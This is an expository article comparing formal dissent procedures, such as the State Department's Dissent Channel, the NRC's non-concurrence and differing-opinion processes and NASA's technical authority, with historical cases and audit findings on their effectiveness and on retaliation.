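# Formal dissent channels and minority reports in safety-critical research organizations

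## What formal dissent is and how its forms differ

Formal dissent is disagreement that someone inside an organization puts on record through an official procedure. Space agencies, nuclear regulators, foreign ministries, intelligence services and scientific committees all have such procedures. These organizations' errors can kill people or mislead governments, and the person who notices an error is often junior to the person who signs the decision. The procedures differ a good deal, and their defenders disagree about what makes dissent honest and able to change a decision, and what turns it into a ritual.

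In a hypothetical case, a panel reviewing a shut-off valve drafts a report saying that a test shows the valve closes at full flow. One engineer on the panel has read the test data and knows that the test ran at 60 percent of full flow, so the claim is an extrapolation. She points this out in a meeting and the chair thanks her, but the claim stays in the draft. What she can do next depends on where she works.

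If the organization has a private dissent channel, she can write to its senior leaders. A staff office receives her message, shows it to a few of them and must send her a considered reply within two or three months. Her colleagues on the panel may never learn that she wrote, and the report can be released before she gets a reply.

In other organizations, dissenters object to the report itself. A dissenter refuses to approve the draft, gives reasons on a form, and can require a written answer before the report is released. After its release, the dissenter can still challenge the report's position, and experts who had no part in the report will re-examine the data.

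Some organizations require a project to get approval from an engineering official outside its chain of command. An engineer concerned about a valve, for example, can take her data to that official. If the official agrees with her, the project has to test the valve at full flow or argue its case to more senior managers.

When a committee publishes its findings, a member who disagrees with the majority can write a minority opinion. If she disagrees about a valve, for example, her signed statement appears with the report that gives the majority's conclusion, so readers can see both.

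The panel may instead want a single text that every member accepts, in which case the members negotiate the disputed sentence. They may soften it until the dissenting member accepts it, or leave it unchanged and add a reservation, often a footnote, recording that one member does not accept the claim above 60 percent of full flow.

### What counts as formal dissent

Formal dissent, by definition, leaves a record. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, employees who disagree with a draft can ask to be removed from its list of approvers. Under the agency's rules (NRC, 2020), this does not count as a non-concurrence, the agency's term for a reviewer's recorded refusal to approve a draft. The supervisor must tell the signer about the disagreement, but the official copy of the document no longer shows that the employee was ever on the list, so a later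 reader of the document could not find the dissent.

NASA, in *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), adds a threshold of importance. It defines formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the person judges to be against the agency's interests, and the disagreement must matter enough to need a timely ruling from higher management. Most disagreement in any healthy organization is ordinary argument that falls below this threshold. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) observed with approval that most dissent in the US State Department happens in memos, meetings and conversations. The NRC normally requires informal discussion before anyone files a non-concurrence. Its staff make thousands of decisions a year and use the formal procedures about ten times or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Such a low count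 may mean that informal argument settles nearly everything, or that people are afraid to go further.

People who object through ordinary argument have few guarantees that anyone will consider their objection. In routine clearance between offices, for example, State Department rules allow the office in charge to submit a matter for decision without the concurrence or dissent of an office that is delaying it. A formal procedure entitles the objector to have someone consider the objection.

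Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing, usually to outsiders such as a regulator, a legislature or the press, though sometimes to an inspector general within the government. The engineer thinks honest colleagues have drawn too strong a conclusion, which is not an accusation of wrongdoing. If she believed that the test team had altered the data, most organizations would handle her complaint outside the dissent channel. The State Department's manual and the NRC's rules both send complaints about lawbreaking, fraud and waste to the agency's inspector general. Some early messages in the State Department's channel did concern waste, fraud and abuse, as The Foreign Service Journal recounts, but the channel narrowed to foreign policy after the department gained an inspector general's office in 1986 and Congress passed laws to protect whistleblowers. Dissent and whistleblowing still overlap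 in cases of reprisal, meaning punishment of a person for dissenting, which go to the inspector general.

Assigned dissent is criticism by someone told to argue the other side, such as a devil's advocate or a red team. If the chair had told the engineer to attack the report, she might have written the same paragraph about flow rates. But the chair would have learned less from the fact that she wrote it, because she would have looked for something to attack even if she thought the report was sound.

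### Six questions to ask of any procedure

Under the State Department's first rule on dissent, from February 1971, officers who could not agree with a report were "free to submit a dissenting statement without fear of pressure or penalty." The rule did not specify who could dissent or to whom, as The Foreign Service Journal's *The State Department Dissent Channel* notes.

A workable dissent procedure has to specify who may object, whether the objection comes before or after the decision, who receives it, who must answer it and by when, who may read it, and whether it stops any action.

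Organizations differ over whether contractors, who do much of the technical work in many agencies, may use formal dissent channels. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), the chapter of its manual that governs the channel, excludes them, and so do the NRC's rules on non-concurrence. The NRC (2023) lets contractors file a differing professional opinion, which challenges a position the agency has already adopted, but does not let them appeal if they lose. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, which date from when the agency still called formal dissent a "Dissenting Opinion", go beyond permission and describe speaking up on safety as a fundamental responsibility of every employee or team member. Such a duty makes silence harder to excuse afterwards, but does not by itself make speaking up safer.

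Objecting after a document is issued means asking the organization to admit a mistake, which is a larger request than asking colleagues to change a draft. The NRC therefore uses a more elaborate procedure for these later objections: a panel of experts independent of the issue, a decision by a senior manager, and, for employees, an appeal to the agency's top operating official or to the Commission.

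The table gives the answers for each form, with two rows for objections tied to a document because the NRC handles drafts and settled positions separately. The State Department's deadlines come from the 1998 text, and the Congressional Research Service (2017) reported the same ones. The NRC's deadlines are targets from a March 2026 revision. According to Nuclear News, non-concurrences had previously taken 59 business days, and the old goal for differing professional opinions was 135. The last two rows describe the usual pattern, but individual committees depart from it.

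| Form | Who may object | Before or after the decision | To whom | Who answers, and by when | Who may read it | Does it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private channel (State Department) | Citizen employees of the department and related agencies | Either | The Secretary of State and four other senior officials, through the Policy Planning Staff | Policy Planning Staff: acknowledgement in 2 working days, full reply normally in 30–60 | The recipients, plus officials whom the Policy Planning director adds | No |
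| Objection to a draft: non-concurrence (NRC) | Employees who wrote, contributed to or are reviewing the document | Before | The manager above the document's signer | That manager, in 11–15 business days | Normally all NRC staff; the public if management agrees | Yes, normally until the review is complete |
| Objection to a settled position: differing professional opinion (NRC) | Employees and contractors | After | An office director or regional administrator, with advice from a panel | That official, in 11–21 business days | Those who need to know while the case is open; the public later if management agrees | Not by itself |
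| Independent authority (NASA) | Any employee or team member | Either | The next level of management, and if necessary each level up to the Administrator | The manager at that level, in a "timely" way | Both sides, affected parties and the managers above them | Yes, where the project needs the independent official's approval |
| Minority opinion | Committee members | As the committee finishes its report | Readers of the report | Nobody has to | Anyone who can read the report | No |
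| Reservation | Parties to the text | Before adoption | The drafting group, then readers | The group, by bargaining over the wording | Anyone who can read the text | Sometimes: under a consensus rule, a refusal to accept the text can hold it up |

At the NRC, a non-concurrence delays a document only until management has considered the objection, and in rare cases the signer may go ahead sooner. After the review, the signer can issue the document unchanged. The objector must then carry out any tasks that follow from a decision she thinks is wrong.

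NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* is unusual in that it allows a dispute to go up in a memorandum approved by a representative of each view. The memorandum must identify the facts on which both sides agree. In the valve case, both sides would agree at the outset that the test ran at 60 percent of full flow, so the senior manager would have to judge only the extrapolation.

### Candid, consequential and ritual

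Dissent is candid when people state what they believe as strongly as they believe it. Checking this requires other evidence of their belief, such as an email to a colleague, a notebook, later testimony or an anonymous survey. If the engineer tells a friend that the test proves nothing about full flow, but writes on the form that further data might be useful, the form is not candid. The NRC asks objectors to leave out proper names and anything that a reader could take as derogatory or unprofessional. This probably limits candor little when the subject is flow rates, but it may limit it more when the real objection is to one manager's judgement.

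Dissent is consequential when it changes a decision, its conditions or its stated grounds, or when it forces a reasoned reply. Comparing the draft with the final version would show whether the organization had rejected the valve, approved it only up to 60 percent of full flow, or approved it for full flow based on different evidence. A reasoned reply is the weakest of these effects, and counting it is generous, so a fair test has to require more than a repetition of the sentence about the valve. The NRC has a good standard, under which the written evaluation should contain enough detail for an independent reader to understand the basis for the decision.

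The agency also records on each form whether the objector concurred, accepted some changes but still objected, continued to object outright, or dropped the matter, or whether the document was withdrawn. These entries are useful evidence, but they don't show whether an employee who concurred had won the argument or just grown tired of it.

Dissent is ritual when the organization files it without any effect on the decision or the reasoning behind it. Prompt acknowledgement and candour don't change that. Whether the objector was right is a separate question. If an engineer objects that a report ignores flow rate, and the reply shows that flow rate makes no difference to this type of valve, she was wrong, but her dissent was still consequential because the report now rests on an argument that somebody has checked.

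Records do not always show whether dissent had consequences. According to The Foreign Service Journal, recent messages in the State Department's dissent channel have led to new policies and prompted conversations within bureaus about how to dissent. The new policies would count as consequences, but the conversations would count only if they altered a decision or its grounds. Because the messages remain classified, outsiders cannot match a particular message to a particular change. The Congressional Research Service had the same difficulty in 2017.

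### What a safety case is

Many safety-critical decisions now rest on a safety case, which gives a dissenter something specific to challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it in essence as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means; in one illustration, the risk is unacceptable if an AI system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and then it goes to whoever decides. The system is assumed unsafe until the argument is convincing, so the developer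 must follow the rules and also explain why following them makes the system safe.

In these terms, the engineer accepts the evidence but disputes an inference. A specific reason for doubt like hers is called a defeater. Buhl and colleagues report that critics consider good safety cases very hard to write or review, so poor ones give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. If review is as hard as the critics say, it is very important that reviewers who see a gap say so and get an answer.

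### Where the defenders disagree

Defenders of private channels think people write more frankly, and superiors listen better, when nobody else is watching. The State Department protects this privacy by threatening to discipline employees who reveal a message or its author to unauthorized people. Defenders of publication reply that secrecy also hides bad responses. Readers who can see both the objection and the response can judge whether the organization dealt with the objection.

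A second dispute is over whether dissenters should have only a voice or also a veto. People who want only a voice expect a good argument to persuade, and they worry that a power to block would turn each disagreement into a fight over the schedule. People who want a veto, or at least an independent official who can withhold approval, doubt that argument alone can persuade a manager with a deadline. Even a power to delay can expose the person who uses it to blame. Under the NRC's rules, objectors should not be held accountable for late documents, presumably because the drafters thought they might be blamed.

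Organizations also have to choose between relying on people who really disagree and appointing people to disagree. Real dissenters may be absent, frightened, or mistaken about what matters. An appointed critic is always available and runs less personal risk, but colleagues may not take an objection seriously if they know the critic was told to find one.

The last disagreement is over whether critics should work inside or outside the organization. Insiders usually know more about the data than outsiders, but they have less freedom because they depend on the organization for their pay. NASA's compromise is to use independent officials, called technical authorities, who work inside the agency but outside the project. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace the arrangement to a recommendation by the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The NRC also leaves an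 outside route open, because filing a differing professional opinion does not affect an employee's right to take a safety concern to the inspector general or to Congress.

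## The case for a private channel to the top of the organization

Defenders of private channels start from how information travels through a foreign ministry. An officer at an embassy writes a report, the ambassador decides whether to send it, and a desk officer in Washington decides whether to read it. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) quotes a veteran desk officer who admitted leaving embassy cables unread when work piled up.

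A private channel gets around both obstacles. The officer writes to the Secretary of State without needing anyone's clearance, and the Secretary's staff must answer. Because outsiders never see the exchange, the officer can be blunt without embarrassing the government, and the Secretary can give way without a public defeat. The Foreign Service Journal argued in its 2023 history of the State Department's Dissent Channel that keeping messages in-house and answering them quickly "enables more honesty and candor." The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) reports that Nicholas Burns, the department's third-ranking official under Condoleezza Rice, also thought internal discussion depended on confidentiality. Burns and one of the history's two authors had worked on the receiving end of the channel, so their view needs checking against what happened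 to actual messages.

### Origins in the Vietnam years

The Vietnam War killed 39 Foreign Service officers in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia between 1965 and 1975, and many younger officers wanted a way to object to it. In 1970 a group of them signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia. The 2023 history reports more than 50 signers and dates the letter to November, while The Foreign Service Journal (2011) reports 20 signers and dates it to April. April is more likely, because President Nixon announced the invasion that month and Bird also places the letter on the eve of the invasion. Someone leaked the letter, and Nixon telephoned a senior official, U. Alexis Johnson, in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire the signers, but Johnson put him off.

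The department was also reforming its management that year. Task forces of officials made more than 500 recommendations, one of which became the February 1971 rule that let officers submit a dissenting statement. In November 1971 the department cabled the first instructions for doing so and stressed that dissent should stay in-house, at least at first. The Open Forum, an association of younger officers that the department had recognized in 1967, objected that the instructions did not oblige anyone to act on a dissent. It asked for a designated office that would pass each message to a few senior officials and respond to its recommendations. In April 1972 the department gave that job to its Policy Planning Staff and officially created the Dissent Channel.

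The defenders' argument therefore combines management's wish for privacy with the staff's wish for a guaranteed response. Critics think management gained more from the arrangement, and The Foreign Service Journal's 2011 article accuses the Nixon administration of overselling the channel to the public as a source of influence for ordinary diplomats.

### What happens to a message

Under the State Department's 1998 rules, an officer must try the ordinary routes before using the dissent channel. The channel is for views on substantive foreign policy that the officer cannot express fully and in time through regular reporting. Policy Planning may reject a message that fails this test, and an officer who is unsure whether a message qualifies can ask its staff in confidence.

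The officer writes a telegram or memorandum, labels it "Dissent Channel" and gives her name. The channel is confidential, but the recipients know who is writing. She does not have to show the message to her supervisor. If she gives it to the ambassador to send, the ambassador must release it promptly, and releasing it does not imply agreement. Sending it through the ambassador is awkward when the ambassador is the person she disagrees with.

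Policy Planning immediately sends copies of the dissent message to the Secretary and four other officials, including the Secretary's deputy and the Open Forum's chair. If the author works for another agency, such as the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the head of that agency also gets a copy. The director of Policy Planning may add other senior officials who can help with the answer, taking the author's wishes into account.

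Policy Planning also drafts the reply, which is due within 30 to 60 working days. The chair of the Open Forum has to clear it. This is the procedure's only check on the quality of the answer, and the dissenter has no right of appeal under the rules. In 1983 the chair, John Reinertson, thought the reply to a cable from Poland about economic sanctions was inadequate and wrote directly to the Secretary. Policy Planning officials complained to Bird that he had gone behind their backs.

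The department's rules bar supervisors from criticizing an officer's use of the channel in an appraisal, or marking an officer down for the opinions in a message. An officer who is punished for dissenting can file a grievance, and the penalties for retaliation range from a reprimand to dismissal and, rarely, prosecution. These protections are internal rules, however, and *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that federal whistleblower law does not always cover disagreement over policy. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, told the group that the law's application to dissent channels was "untested."

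Early practice fell well short of these promises. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's Cyprus desk, sent a message opposing Henry Kissinger's policy on the island. Boyatt lost the post within days and waited five months for a bare acknowledgement. In 1977 Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Melbourne, began using the channel because the embassy would not forward reports that contradicted its view of Australian unions. The embassy gave Purcell the lowest rating of his career. In 1978 a grievance board ruled that Purcell had used the channel properly and had been penalized for it. The board ordered the ratings removed, but Purcell had already retired. It declined to reprimand the two ambassadors involved because they were political appointees and had no personnel files in which to record a reprimand.

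### How many messages, and why the count is uncertain

Officers sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the channel from 1972 to 2017, according to The Foreign Service Journal's history, which found 404 in the department's retired files. Bird counted 123 from 1971 to late 1984, and the Congressional Research Service cites more than 200 by 1995. For comparison, the department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees in 2017.

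The yearly figures are less reliable. The Journal gives a record 33 messages for 1977, while Bird gives 28. Such differences are hard to resolve because most of the files are still classified. Counting messages is also a problem, since one with a thousand signers counts once, and so does each cable from a single persistent officer. Purcell sent as many as a dozen in 1977, perhaps more than a third of the record total. That weakens the usual explanation for the peak, that the Carter administration made dissent welcome.

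By 1983 the number had fallen to five, and Bird found only three for most of 1984. Alfred Atherton, the head of the Foreign Service, suggested that the decline might mean the system was working, because officers could get their views into policy papers by other means. Reinertson blamed fear, and many of the officers Bird interviewed said they were afraid to use the channel. However, people with a grievance may have been more willing than others to talk to a journalist.

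### What dissenters asked for and what they got

Many people call a telegram from April 1971 the first message in the channel, though it was sent a year before the channel officially existed. Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, East Pakistan, sent it with members of his staff (seven according to the Journal, 20 according to the Congressional Research Service). They asked the Nixon administration to intervene against the Pakistani army's violence, which they called "selective genocide," and predicted that a new country would emerge, as Bangladesh did that December. The telegram was candid about a government that Nixon was courting, but it did not change the policy. Nixon pressed Rogers to bring Blood back to Washington, and the telegram's main effects were to win support for its view inside the department and to help create the channel.

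In 2016, 51 diplomats used the State Department's Dissent Channel to urge limited military strikes against the Syrian government, which President Obama had resisted. In 2017, nearly 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's order barring travelers from seven Muslim-majority countries. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that the officials who objected "should either get with the program or they can go." Both messages leaked. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that either administration changed its policy, although the leaks fed public debate.

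The candor of these two messages is harder to judge than that of the Blood telegram. The signers presumably meant what they signed, but a text that a thousand people must agree on may be milder or harsher than what any one of them would have written. The evidence of candor is better for the officers Ann Wright, John Brady Kiesling and John H. Brown, who used the channel to oppose the Iraq war. All three also resigned, which suggests they believed what they had written. Their messages did not change the policy either.

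The message from the US embassy in Kabul in July 2021 was closer to what the channel's designers had in mind, because it came from people on the spot with urgent information and a request the department could act on. About two dozen staff warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the department to speed up evacuation. Kabul fell to the Taliban on August 15. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that year that he had taken what he learned through the channel into account, both in his thinking and in what he did. At the end of July the government began flying out some Afghans who had worked for the United States, but it had already been planning those flights, so the timing does not show whether the message made a difference. Any difference it made was not enough to prevent the chaos in August.

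Smaller requests have done better:

- An officer in Panama asked for signs warning American travelers about the dangers of the Pan-American Highway, and the signs went up.
- An officer in Geneva objected in 1984 to a rule that US delegations must vote against all new UN spending. The dispute twice reached the department's top officials. They kept the rule but let the US ambassador to the UN make exceptions.
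- In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes criticized the confusing division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan within the department. According to the citation for an award Holmes later won, department leaders reassessed their approach to the region.

The department could grant most of these requests without asking a president to retreat. The Blood telegram and the Syria and travel-ban messages asked for a president to reverse his own policy, which their recipient, the Secretary of State, could not do alone. One message from the Carter years came closer to succeeding. Junior officers at the US mission to the UN argued against voting to seat the Khmer Rouge as Cambodia's delegation. They persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, but the department's Asia bureau then changed his mind back. The officers lost, but they had forced a real argument, which is a consequence even by a fairly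 strict standard.

This pattern rests on a small and unrepresentative set of cases. Outsiders mostly hear about a message when someone leaks it, and people tend to leak when they are losing the argument. The Congressional Research Service therefore probably understates the channel's influence when it concludes that messages may rarely affect policy. The Journal's history has the opposite weakness, since it credits the channel with wide influence but names no recent example that a reader could check. In 2018 the department declassified many messages and replies, all at least 35 years old, so researchers can now compare some early objections with the answers.

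Even a correct message could go unanswered. An officer in Poland warned that martial law was about to begin, and the department never replied, even after it began.

### Leaks and mass signatures

A message with hundreds of signatures works like a petition. It shows the Secretary how many employees object, which may be useful, and gives each signer some safety in numbers, but the signatures don't improve the argument. Collecting them also means showing the text to hundreds of people before the Secretary sees it, so confidentiality is largely lost. According to The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, the Syria memo's 51 signatures made it the second-largest message up to 2017, after the travel-ban memo, so collecting hundreds of signatures is fairly new.

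The Journal's history objects that a leak can turn "an apolitical policy tool into a political weapon," which either side can use. Officials who expect their reply to be leaked will write it for the public, and they may show the next message to fewer of the people who could help answer it. This harms later dissenters who have specific information and don't want publicity, such as the officer in Geneva.

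This is a good argument for keeping such messages private, but it is weaker for protests against a policy that a president has already announced, because the senders have little to gain from a confidential reply. The Congressional Research Service credits only one message with an effect on a major policy, a 1992 dissent on Bosnia that it calls an impetus to the 1995 Dayton peace accords, and that message had also leaked. A single case cannot show that the leak helped, but it is evidence against the idea that a message's influence depends on privacy.

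### The channel in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 more than 700 diplomats and civil servants signed a message asking Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop dismantling USAID and resume foreign aid. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* published extracts while the organizers were still collecting signatures. Some people signed anonymously, which the 1998 format did not anticipate, since it had a space for the author's name. The signers argued that the cuts endangered American personnel and left openings for rival powers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Diplomats in Dissent Cable to Rubio Protest USAID Dismantling* reported that they also said life-saving programs remained without money despite official waivers, a factual claim the department could have checked. The administration went on to dismantle the agency.

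*Defending Development* (Parkhomenko, 2026) reports that the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, later gave an award for constructive dissent to ten officers who had submitted a message against the dismantling that same month. It was probably the same message, though the award citation does not mention 700 signers. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), which the union publishes, credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries. If it did, it worked by reaching people whom the channel's rules are meant to exclude. The winners were less sure of its effect. Eric Burkett was proud of having taken a stand "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been," and Andrea Capellán said the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message existed.

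Other signs suggest that officers now have less reason to trust the channel. An opinion article in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) contrasted the current climate of fear with the period before January 2025, when the Secretary read every message. Raw Story, relaying The New York Times, reported that orientation training for new employees no longer covers the channel. The department has also begun rating diplomats on their "fidelity" to the administration, and 77 percent of the more than 2,100 diplomats who answered a union survey called this a major or moderate concern, according to AFSA's *At the Breaking Point* (2025). The old rule against marking officers down for dissent offers little reassurance if a supervisor can lower an officer's fidelity score without mentioning the dissent message.

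The union's president, John Dinkelman, said that fear of retaliation was going to "close people down" (McBrien, Dinkelman and Patja, 2026, *The U.S. Foreign Service at a 'Breaking Point,' with John Dinkelman*). The union has said that the department recalled some diplomats after they sent unwelcome analysis. *Union Says US Diplomats Are Withholding Candid Analysis* reports that a department spokesperson replied that Rubio values candid insights. In October 2026 a group of former national security officials asked the department's inspector general to investigate news reports that officials had asked candidates for promotion how they voted (The Steady State, 2026, *The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*). The department denies those reports. None of this evidence measures use of the channel, and the union is in open conflict with the department's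 leaders.

The State Department's dissent channel still formally exists. *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), revised in September, requires employees to submit public statements about foreign policy for advance approval, even when they speak as private citizens, but exempts messages sent through the "internal dissent channel".

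## The case for tying each objection to a document and a written answer

A message in the State Department's dissent channel can attack a whole foreign policy, and the reply can be equally broad. At the NRC, by contrast, an objector has to identify the document or position she disputes, and a particular official has to respond to it on the record. Defenders of this design think a specific objection is harder to dismiss. If an engineer points to one sentence and gives her reasons, a reply that avoids the sentence will look evasive to anyone who later reads the file.

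The design also fits a principle the NRC sets for all its work, that final decisions must rest on all the information and "must be documented with reasons explicitly stated" (quoted in Harrison, 2018, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review of both procedures). For the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a consultant surveyed about 20 other federal agencies and found their programs less formal, although the Department of Energy had modeled its own on the NRC's.

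### Objecting to a draft

Suppose the engineer in the valve example works at the NRC. Under the NRC's 2020 rules, she can file a non-concurrence only once the draft report starts circulating for approval. She tells her supervisor and the official who will sign the report. She then normally has five business days to fill in a form saying what is wrong, how it affects the agency's mission and what she would do instead. She is entitled to a written answer only if she ticks the box on the form requesting a written evaluation.

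A program manager checks that the objector is eligible and may bring her and the deciding manager together to look for a quick settlement. If that fails, her supervisor adds comments, and the manager above the report's signer takes charge of the objection. This manager appoints a coordinator, who summarizes the objector's concerns and sends her the summary to correct. Once they agree on it, the coordinator writes the evaluation.

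The whole package then goes back to everyone whose approval the report needs. Colleagues who have already approved it can read the engineer's argument and withdraw their approval. This step is underrated because it puts her case before people who understand flow rates and have no stake in defending the signer. The signer normally issues the report only after the manager has signed the form. If the report is going to the commissioners who head the agency, the form goes with it.

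When the NRC introduced the procedure in 2006, the official who was about to sign a document also ruled on any objection to it. The 2020 revision gave that decision to that official's manager. If an engineer who objected to a report later approves it, the report does not include her objection, but the objection form stays in the agency's records.

### Challenging a settled position

After the report comes out, the engineer can file a differing professional opinion. She has to say where the agency recorded its position, why she disagrees, and what could happen if the agency does not change its mind. She also rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue. The NRC's 2023 rules exclude anonymous filings, but a manager can file on her behalf and keep her name from everyone else. The rules set a target of 135 business days, divided as follows:

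1. **Screening, 10 days.** The program manager can turn away an issue that the agency has already considered, unless there is significant new information.
2. **Quick settlement, 10 days.** The program manager looks for an agreement between the objector and the deciding official. If they reach one and she withdraws the filing, the case closes.
3. **Choosing a panel, 10 days.** The panel normally has three members, one of them from a list the objector supplies. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office, and no member should have authority over her.
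4. **Review, 75 days.** The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, examines the records, interviews people and writes a report. It must ignore her qualifications and her possible motives.
5. **Decision, 30 days.** An office director or regional administrator reads the panel's report, which is not binding, and sends her a written decision with reasons.

An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's top operating official, or to the Commission if her office reports to it. The official who ruled against her submits a written statement of views. The appeal decision is final. She may ask the agency to publish the file, but management decides whether to release it and what to black out. Whatever it decides, the program manager posts a summary on an internal website.

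The rules on choosing a panel came from experience. In one case that auditors described in 2000, every panel member reported to a director who disagreed with the objector, and the panel rejected the objection. A later panel whose members did not report to that director reversed the decision.

### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, gave the NRC new estimates of the shaking that three nearby faults could produce. Peck saw that the estimates exceeded the shaking assumed for one of the earthquakes in the plant's design basis, the set of conditions its safety equipment must withstand. He argued that the reactors should shut down until somebody showed, by the methods the license required, that the plant would survive an earthquake,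 though he did not claim that it would fail in one.

Peck began with a non-concurrence on an inspection report in early 2012. The NRC issued the report anyway, and in July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion. In the spring of 2014, the agency answered that engineers had already analyzed the plant for stronger shaking from another fault, the Hosgri, so the plant could withstand the shaking in the new estimates. Peck thought the Hosgri analysis didn't resolve his objection, because it used more lenient assumptions than the license required for the design earthquake. He appealed, and in September 2014 the executive director, Mark Satorius, ruled against him. The NRC then published the file, which the Associated Press had already reported on.

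The reactors ran throughout. Even so, this was consequential dissent in the weakest sense, because Peck forced a reasoned reply that outsiders can now compare with his argument. The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about which analysis was decisive under the license. If an inspector had raised the same worry in a meeting, there would probably be no record of that disagreement. But the answer took 14 months, which would have been a long wait if Peck had been right, and everyone who ruled on his challenge worked for the agency whose position he was challenging.

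Other NRC engineers went outside the internal procedures. In January 2012 one of the three phases of the off-site power supply failed at the Byron plant in Illinois. The plant's protective systems did not detect the fault, and safety equipment went without usable power until the operators worked out what had happened. Nearly every US reactor had the same weakness. In February 2016 seven NRC electrical engineers, acting as private citizens, petitioned the agency to make plant owners fix it or shut down. The rule they used lets anyone ask the NRC to take enforcement action and requires written reasons for any refusal.

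The engineers therefore still wanted a specific request and a written answer. The petition added a public file from the first day. One group's choice is weak evidence that staff had lost faith in the internal procedures, but it does suggest that some experts saw an advantage in having the public watch while the agency decided.

### How often objections changed a decision

Nobody seems to have published a full count of outcomes. The closest is the 2002 review, for which a panel of five managers and a union representative read all 47 challenges to agency positions filed since 1994, looking for people who deserved recognition. The panel picked out 16 promising cases, then judged that three fell short, that the agency had already rewarded six adequately, and that seven still deserved recognition. Two of those seven had led to "changed and improved regulatory decisions."

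Two in 47 is a minimum, because the six objectors with earlier awards may also have changed decisions, as may others whose cases the panel thought minor. The 13 filings that the panel thought worth recognizing, a little over a quarter, are perhaps a better measure of the program's value. That is a respectable share for a procedure that people use only after ordinary argument has failed. However, the panel members were mostly managers, and they were not asked whether the agency had wrongly rejected any of the other filings.

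Objectors viewed the NRC's program less favorably. Auditors interviewed 59 people, including 27 who had filed objections, for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000). Of the 21 filers with an opinion on whether the program was effective, 11 said it was not. Only nine of the 27 believed the agency had directly addressed their issue, yet 18 said they would file again, some because they were convinced the issue was important. One former employee said that a panel member had to check calculations that the panel member himself had made.

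The auditors also found long delays. At the time, an objector first raised the case with her own office and could then take it to the top of the agency. The offices were supposed to answer within 49 days, but their averages ranged from 45 to 198 days, and only one of the seven offices examined met the milestones. Cases that went to the top averaged about 200 days, excluding one that was still open after six years and another that had taken five years. Including both would have raised the average to more than 900 days. Record-keeping was so poor that the auditors could not find an accurate list of cases.

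The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) covered objections to draft documents. Auditors found 20 forms from three years, though they suspected there were more, and interviewed 43 people (17 objectors, 14 managers responsible for the documents and 12 signers). They judged the procedure valuable and generally sound, but 70 percent of interviewees misunderstood their own rights or duties. Some objectors thought the procedure had succeeded if management considered their view, while some signers thought raising a view was enough, a standard that even a purely ritual objection would meet.

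### Whether objectors suffer for it

In the 2000 audit, 16 of the 27 objectors said that some form of retaliation follows a filing. Eighteen of the people interviewed described 30 instances of what they saw as retaliation or discouragement. Four instances concerned appraisals or careers, and three concerned investigations of the person who had raised the issue. The largest group, six, concerned panels that had not dealt with the exact issue or managers who had not carried out a panel's recommendations. These six were failures to answer rather than reprisals, though they may discourage people just as much.

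Some objectors had said that their appraisals suffered, so in 2010 the auditors compared the available appraisals from before and after each objection. Three people had received lower scores afterwards. Nothing in the appraisals linked the scores to the objections, but a supervisor who wanted to punish someone would be unlikely to write that down. The auditors also did not report how often scores fell among employees who had not objected, so the three cases are weak evidence for or against retaliation.

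Later accounts overstated this evidence. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) cited a report by the NRC's enforcement office, which runs both procedures, for the claim that the inspector general had substantiated several complaints of poor appraisals after employees objected. If that refers to the 2010 audit, the auditors had confirmed only the lower scores. The same article described a survey of objectors in which three quarters reported poor appraisals, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities and 25 percent thought they had lost promotions. Those percentages match six, five and two people out of eight, so they may describe very few people. Only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views, a result that must come from a larger group.

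In 2013 and again in 2016, the NRC surveyed people who had filed differing professional opinions, and it included the results in an internal study of reprisal. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) released the study with these figures blacked out, on the grounds that so few people had taken part that the numbers might identify them. Lochbaum (2018) says in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that he obtained the full page from a confidential source. The percentages suggest that about nine people answered in 2013. In 2016 every respondent reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, thinks there were more because several people told him privately that they had answered this way.

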